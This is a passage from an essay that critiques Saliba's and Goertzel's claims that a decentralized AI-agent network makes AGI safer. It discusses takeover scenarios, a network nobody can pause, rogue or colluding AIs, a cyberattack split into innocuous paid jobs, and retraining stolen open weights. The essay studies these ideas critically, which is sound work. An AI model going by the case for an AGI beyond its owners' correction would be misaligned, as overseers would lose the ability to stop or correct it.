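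Coinbase's x402 is a more direct competitor. It uses the long-neglected web status code 402 ("payment required"). An agent requests a service, receives a price, and repeats the request with a signed payment attached. A third party called a facilitator usually checks the payment and settles it on a blockchain. Monad, a blockchain that supports x402, describes facilitators as optional but recommends them for real use, partly because they can combine many payments into one transaction.

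Combining payments weakens Saliba's argument that a third party would cost more than a tiny payment is worth, because the cost of using the blockchain is spread over the whole batch. Circle now offers USDC payments through x402 as small as $0.000001, a hundredth of the price of his translation.

HyperCycle's remaining advantage would be independence, because two agents could pay each other even if Circle or a facilitator refused to serve them. HyperCycle has mostly not achieved this yet, since its payments usually use Circle's dollar stablecoin, its node managers hold customers' balances, and its agents find one another through a registry that HyperCycle provides.

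## The argument that decentralized AGI is safer

Saliba thinks the network that lets AI agents pay one another could also make AGI safer. His CoinDesk biography calls the internet of AI the "highest probable path towards safer AGI". He makes the argument in pieces across several interviews, and it comes down to four premises:

1. AGI is near and will improve itself quickly.
2. Anyone who controls AGI alone can impose their own ethics on everyone else.
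3. No single owner can steer a network whose parts belong to many people.
4. Such a network can reach AGI before any company or government, because joining it pays.

The argument also needs a fifth premise, that an AGI nobody can steer will treat people well. Saliba mostly assumes this, though he said on the Mindplex Podcast that nobody can guarantee a decentralized AGI will benefit humanity. He added that nobody has shown a centralized one would be safer.

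### Why a single owner is dangerous

Saliba's test for AGI is whether a system can improve itself given only time and resources, and he sees danger in it doing so repeatedly. In his example, the machine becomes 10 times smarter in 10 days, and its owner then asks it to do the same again. If each round brought the same gain, it would be 1,000 times smarter after 30 days. Later rounds might well be harder, but even a few weeks' lead could be decisive.

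On The Jim Rutt Show, Saliba imagined a central entity with an AGI far more intelligent than all of humanity. The entity decides that eliminating people with beards is ethical, and its AGI finds plenty of ways to do it. The entity is sincere, so the example illustrates that good intentions don't help people who disagree with them. On the Mindplex Podcast, he added that a company with humanity's interests at heart today may not have them tomorrow, and that no AI company would be happy for a rival to reach AGI first.

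This is the strongest part of his case, and even people who don't endorse his solution have the same worry. Luisa Rodriguez introduced a 2025 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, by warning that a handful of superintelligent systems would "effectively control everything". She also said that nobody knows how to specify what values those systems will have, a problem that applies to Saliba's network too.

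### Owning the parts and steering the whole

Saliba pictures a safer AGI in which the Chinese own the image engine, the Americans own the perception component and the Germans own the translators, so that no country could control the whole system.

But someone could steer such a network without owning it. Suppose a criminal divides a cyberattack into 1,000 small jobs, such as translating a manual, checking code for faults or writing a polite email. Each agent sees an ordinary paid request. Saliba argues that a billion owners could never all agree to do something bad, but they could contribute to this attack without agreeing to it, by selling their usual services to a customer whose purpose they can't see. Owners could refuse suspicious jobs, and a reputation system might catch repeat offenders, but both are harder when customers can be anonymous.

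Ownership could also become concentrated. Saliba's billion nodes have a billion different owners, but under HyperCycle's license rules, about 1,900 licenses of the largest size would be enough for that many nodes.

The quality of the nodes matters even more than their number. In one of Saliba's own examples, a translation agent is so accurate that almost every AI wants to use it. It spreads to 1,000 locations and grows in value from $100,000 to $100 million, all of which belongs to one person. That is harmless for translation, but if the same happened with planning or scientific reasoning, one owner could control the part that everyone else depends on.

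Saliba responds to the concern about concentration by saying that HyperCycle has fixed the factory rules in code it can't change, and that other people would eventually create 99.9 percent of the nodes. This could protect owners from HyperCycle but not from other owners.

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann make a more careful case for decentralization in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*. They argue that civilization is already a superintelligence, made up of people, institutions and machines that pursue different goals and mostly deal with one another voluntarily. They want many separate AGIs to join it, with checks and balances and none able to dominate. They also consider secure computers essential, because an AGI that can break into other systems doesn't need to bargain with them. HyperCycle could help with the bargaining, but Saliba describes no limit on how much of the network one owner could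 dominate.

### When the network itself becomes the AGI

Saliba also thinks the network as a whole could become the AGI, which Peterson and colleagues do not propose. He compares AI agents to neurons and HyperCycle to the connections between them, and he told Pandey in 2025 that the agents' collaboration "will lead to emergence and non-stop evolutionary cycles".

Saliba doesn't explain how this would happen. Markets solve problems that none of their members could solve alone, but a market in translations doesn't redesign itself. To pass Saliba's own test, the network would need some way to improve the whole system without human help. The idea isn't absurd, though. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes "emergent agency", in which a group of AIs develops goals or abilities that its members lack, but lists it as a source of risk.

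Saliba's main safeguard is human disagreement. He says people can't agree on what "ethics" means, so nobody could persuade an AGI owned by the whole world to eliminate people with beards. But he also says this AGI would be free to work out for itself what is better, and would probably make great decisions because it would be so intelligent. Disagreement among the owners might keep them from giving the AGI a terrible order, but it wouldn't prevent the AGI from deciding to do something terrible by itself, and it would make it harder for people to agree on a correction.

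A similar problem affects his claim that the network could overpower a dangerous AI. He imagines one company's AI reaching 63 on a scale of 100 while the world's combined AI reaches 99. That combined strength helps only if the network can act together. If its owners can't agree on anything, the company's AI faces many weaker AIs acting separately. A network that can act without its owners' agreement avoids this problem, but then their disagreement no longer restrains it.

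That leaves the AGI's own values. Saliba sees no reason for it to fight people, since there is far more matter and energy beyond Earth than on it. But Earth's resources are the closest, and an AGI could harm people while pursuing something else. Goertzel would like to believe that superintelligence tends toward compassion, but he told Liron Shapira in the podcast debate *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* that he had tried to convince himself of this and had not "quite managed to yet".

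Goertzel's fallback is to build compassion into the first AGI. That option is less available to Saliba. He told Pandey that every AI can join HyperCycle "without exception", and a network can't be neutral in this way and also determine its members' values.

### Who could stop it

Saliba wants to build something that nobody can stop. On the Mindplex Podcast, he described telling a senior Microsoft engineer how Microsoft's partners could resell its AI's answers through HyperCycle. When the engineer realized that Microsoft couldn't prevent this, Saliba said that was his intention. Microsoft could presumably still close a partner's account.

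A central developer can at least choose to stop its own work. Goertzel reports in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* that the AI company Anthropic wants to preserve "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", but adds that several of his colleagues doubt the company plans to slow down anytime soon.

A company can pause because a few people have the authority to decide, but those same people can also decide to start again or never to stop. This dependence on a few people's judgment worries Saliba, but his network would be worse in an emergency. If the AGI began to behave dangerously and 90 percent of a billion node owners switched off their machines, a hundred million nodes would still be running. Their owners would also have a new reason to continue, because most of their competitors had left.

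HyperCycle currently relies on its own registry and on Circle's digital dollars, which would make it easier to stop. If Saliba succeeds in removing those dependencies, HyperCycle will be harder to stop.

### Goertzel's seven hinges

*Avoiding AGI Catastrophe* also makes a fuller case for decentralization. Goertzel aims for what he calls "acatastrophe", meaning that AI never destroys or terribly harms humanity, even if it doesn't share all human values. He says that whether decentralization helps depends on seven conditions, or "hinges", and he argues that his own design would do well on them. That design runs Hyperon, an AI framework that combines neural networks with logical reasoning and evolving programs, on SingularityNET's ASI:Chain.

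| Hinge | The question | Goertzel's answer for his design |
|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Does AGI need giant data centers that governments can monitor? | No, it can run on scattered, ordinary machines |
| Observability | Can people see what the AGI is doing? | Yes, people can read its logical reasoning |
| Takeoff | Will self-improvement be gradual or sudden? | Unknown, but people could inspect the improvements as they happen |
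| Forkability | Can someone copy the AGI and run it alone? | They can copy the code, but not the live network |
| Lead-scaling | Will the network stay ahead of breakaway copies? | Yes, because more participants make it improve faster |
| Offense–defense | Does AI help attackers or defenders more? | Many independent defenders help, but may not stop an engineered virus |
| Stewardship | Are the people in charge well-meaning and competent? | Participants share control under constitutional limits |

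Much of the argument depends on the chokepoint. The pause Anthropic has in mind would require several labs to stop together and check that the others had stopped. Goertzel replies that nobody could verify a pause if AGI can run on ordinary computers. That is right, but AGI will run on ordinary computers only if Hyperon or something like it works. If AGI needs giant data centers, governments can still watch them. Goertzel treats the loss of a verifiable pause as a given, although his own project would help cause it.

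He acknowledges weaknesses in his design. A group with an AI only a tenth as capable as the global network might still be able to make a catastrophic bioweapon. A determined government might rebuild the network's advantages for itself. Rich participants could also capture the network's governance, which he calls an unsolved engineering problem.

Copying is a particular problem for open models because anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can retrain it to replace its good goals with harmful ones. Goertzel makes this objection to OpenAI's plan to favor defensive abilities over offensive ones, since that preference can be trained away too. Developers also can't take back published weights from anyone who has downloaded them.

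### A network that is hard to copy

In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel proposes a remedy he calls cryptographic laterality, which protects the part of Hyperon that chooses the next reasoning step. He considers this the hardest part of logic-based AI to get right, and so the most valuable part to steal.

The method begins by splitting a secret into shares. To divide the number 42 among three machines, for example, you could give two of them random numbers below 100, such as 17 and 58, and give the last one 67. The shares add up to 142, and the last two digits are the secret. Any two machines that combine their shares learn nothing about it. Other versions let any large enough group use the secret. Machines can also calculate with their shares and reveal only the answer.

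Goertzel would divide Hyperon's controller this way, so that a group of machines could calculate an agent's next action together without assembling the whole controller. A risky question about biology might need approval from trusted machines in several fields and from independent checkers. Most reasoning would stay outside this system because encryption is slow.

His goal can be written as:

capability of any stolen part < danger level < capability of the whole network

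If this worked, a thief could not steal anything catastrophic. But the whole network would exceed the danger level by design, so safety would depend on who was allowed to use it. Goertzel acknowledges that an authorized group could still misuse the network. Attackers could also train an imitation on its answers, or create enough fake identities to form a group of their own. The protection would be weakest at the start, before the network had learned much that a copy would lack.

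The remedy also conflicts with his reliance on observability. Part 1 presents open, readable reasoning as a major safety advantage, but Part 2 proposes hiding the most important part of that reasoning from everyone. Goertzel proposes audit records and proofs that disclose selected facts. These would help, but outsiders would still see less than Part 1 suggests.

This is an early design, and Goertzel says he has only begun the mathematics. Ordinary open-weight models could also join HyperCycle alongside Hyperon, and the design wouldn't protect them because anyone can download their weights.

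### Shapira's objections

Shapira agrees with Goertzel that superintelligence may come soon and could be powerful enough to kill everyone. He likes the idea of decentralized AI but can't see how a large number of superhuman systems would keep one another in balance.

Goertzel expects the AIs to form a "mindplex", something between a society and a single mind, in which they could share thoughts directly instead of talking. He argues that agents solve more problems by cooperating than by fighting. Shapira asked whether this would help if all the AIs were selfish. Goertzel replied that he expects them to care about people if their designers build them properly, but he accepted that a malevolent mindplex is possible. If so, safety depends mostly on the AIs' values and little on the number of owners. Cooperation among AIs could even be the problem, since Hammond and colleagues list collusion as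 one of the main ways groups of AIs can fail.

Shapira also argued that powerful AIs will come into conflict because they share one world, where one achieving its goal may prevent another from achieving its own. Goertzel called this "childish" and said a superintelligence would not be very interested in goals or resources. He compared it to a father who could beat his five-year-old daughter at tag but has better things to do. That isn't very reassuring, because a superintelligence with no interest in competing with people could still harm them while doing something else.

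When Shapira asked whether one AI might go rogue and try to conquer the others, Goertzel said this was more likely in the period between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence. He expects AGI to become significantly superhuman within about six to 12 months, and this period worries him most.

Goertzel says he has mathematical arguments that a compassionate superintelligence would probably stay compassionate as it rewrites itself, partly because it could simulate the effects of a change before making it. He hasn't been able to extend them to an AGI that is only about as intelligent as a person, so he has less assurance that such an AGI would keep its original goals. His team's OmegaClaw agents, which can edit their own code, have sometimes disabled themselves by accident. They now test changes on a copy first, which is sensible but wouldn't necessarily reveal a gradual change in goals.

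### Will the network get there first?

Saliba told Rutt that he would bet his life on AGI arriving before 2029, the year Ray Kurzweil predicted, and suggested 2028. Goertzel expects it around 2029, though he told Shapira it could come as early as 2027 or as late as about 2032.

Recent progress makes the first half of Saliba's forecast look reasonable. Goertzel points out in Part 1 that each generation of coding agents already helps build the next. People are still involved, so this doesn't meet Saliba's definition, but it is closer to it than before.

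But the strongest models still come from centralized developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, not from a network of agents hiring one another. Goertzel told Shapira that he expects to reach AGI before the big companies do, but he also describes his approach as less mature than theirs in many ways. His OmegaClaw agents rely on standard language models for much of their ability.

Saliba expects the network to win because he works on it and knows how fast it can progress. He has also argued that the labs needn't lose, because Microsoft and the others can join and earn money. He told Pandey, in *Navigating the AI Revolution*, that the internet of AI "will outsmart and outperform any single AI". If every AI joined and shared its full abilities, the network would be at least as capable as its best member. But a lab could sell answers while keeping its strongest model private, as the leading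 labs already do.

The incentive to join may also weaken as AGI gets closer. An AI that is bad at Italian benefits from hiring a translator, but one that does nearly everything better than the agents on the network has much less reason to hire them. Even with today's agents, Robert Moir told DL News, the biggest challenge was showing they could deliver real value.

Saliba and Goertzel argue that the network has to exist before AGI does, because it will be too late to decentralize AGI once someone has built it. If they are right about this and about when AGI will arrive, they have roughly two years to build a network that can outperform the labs.
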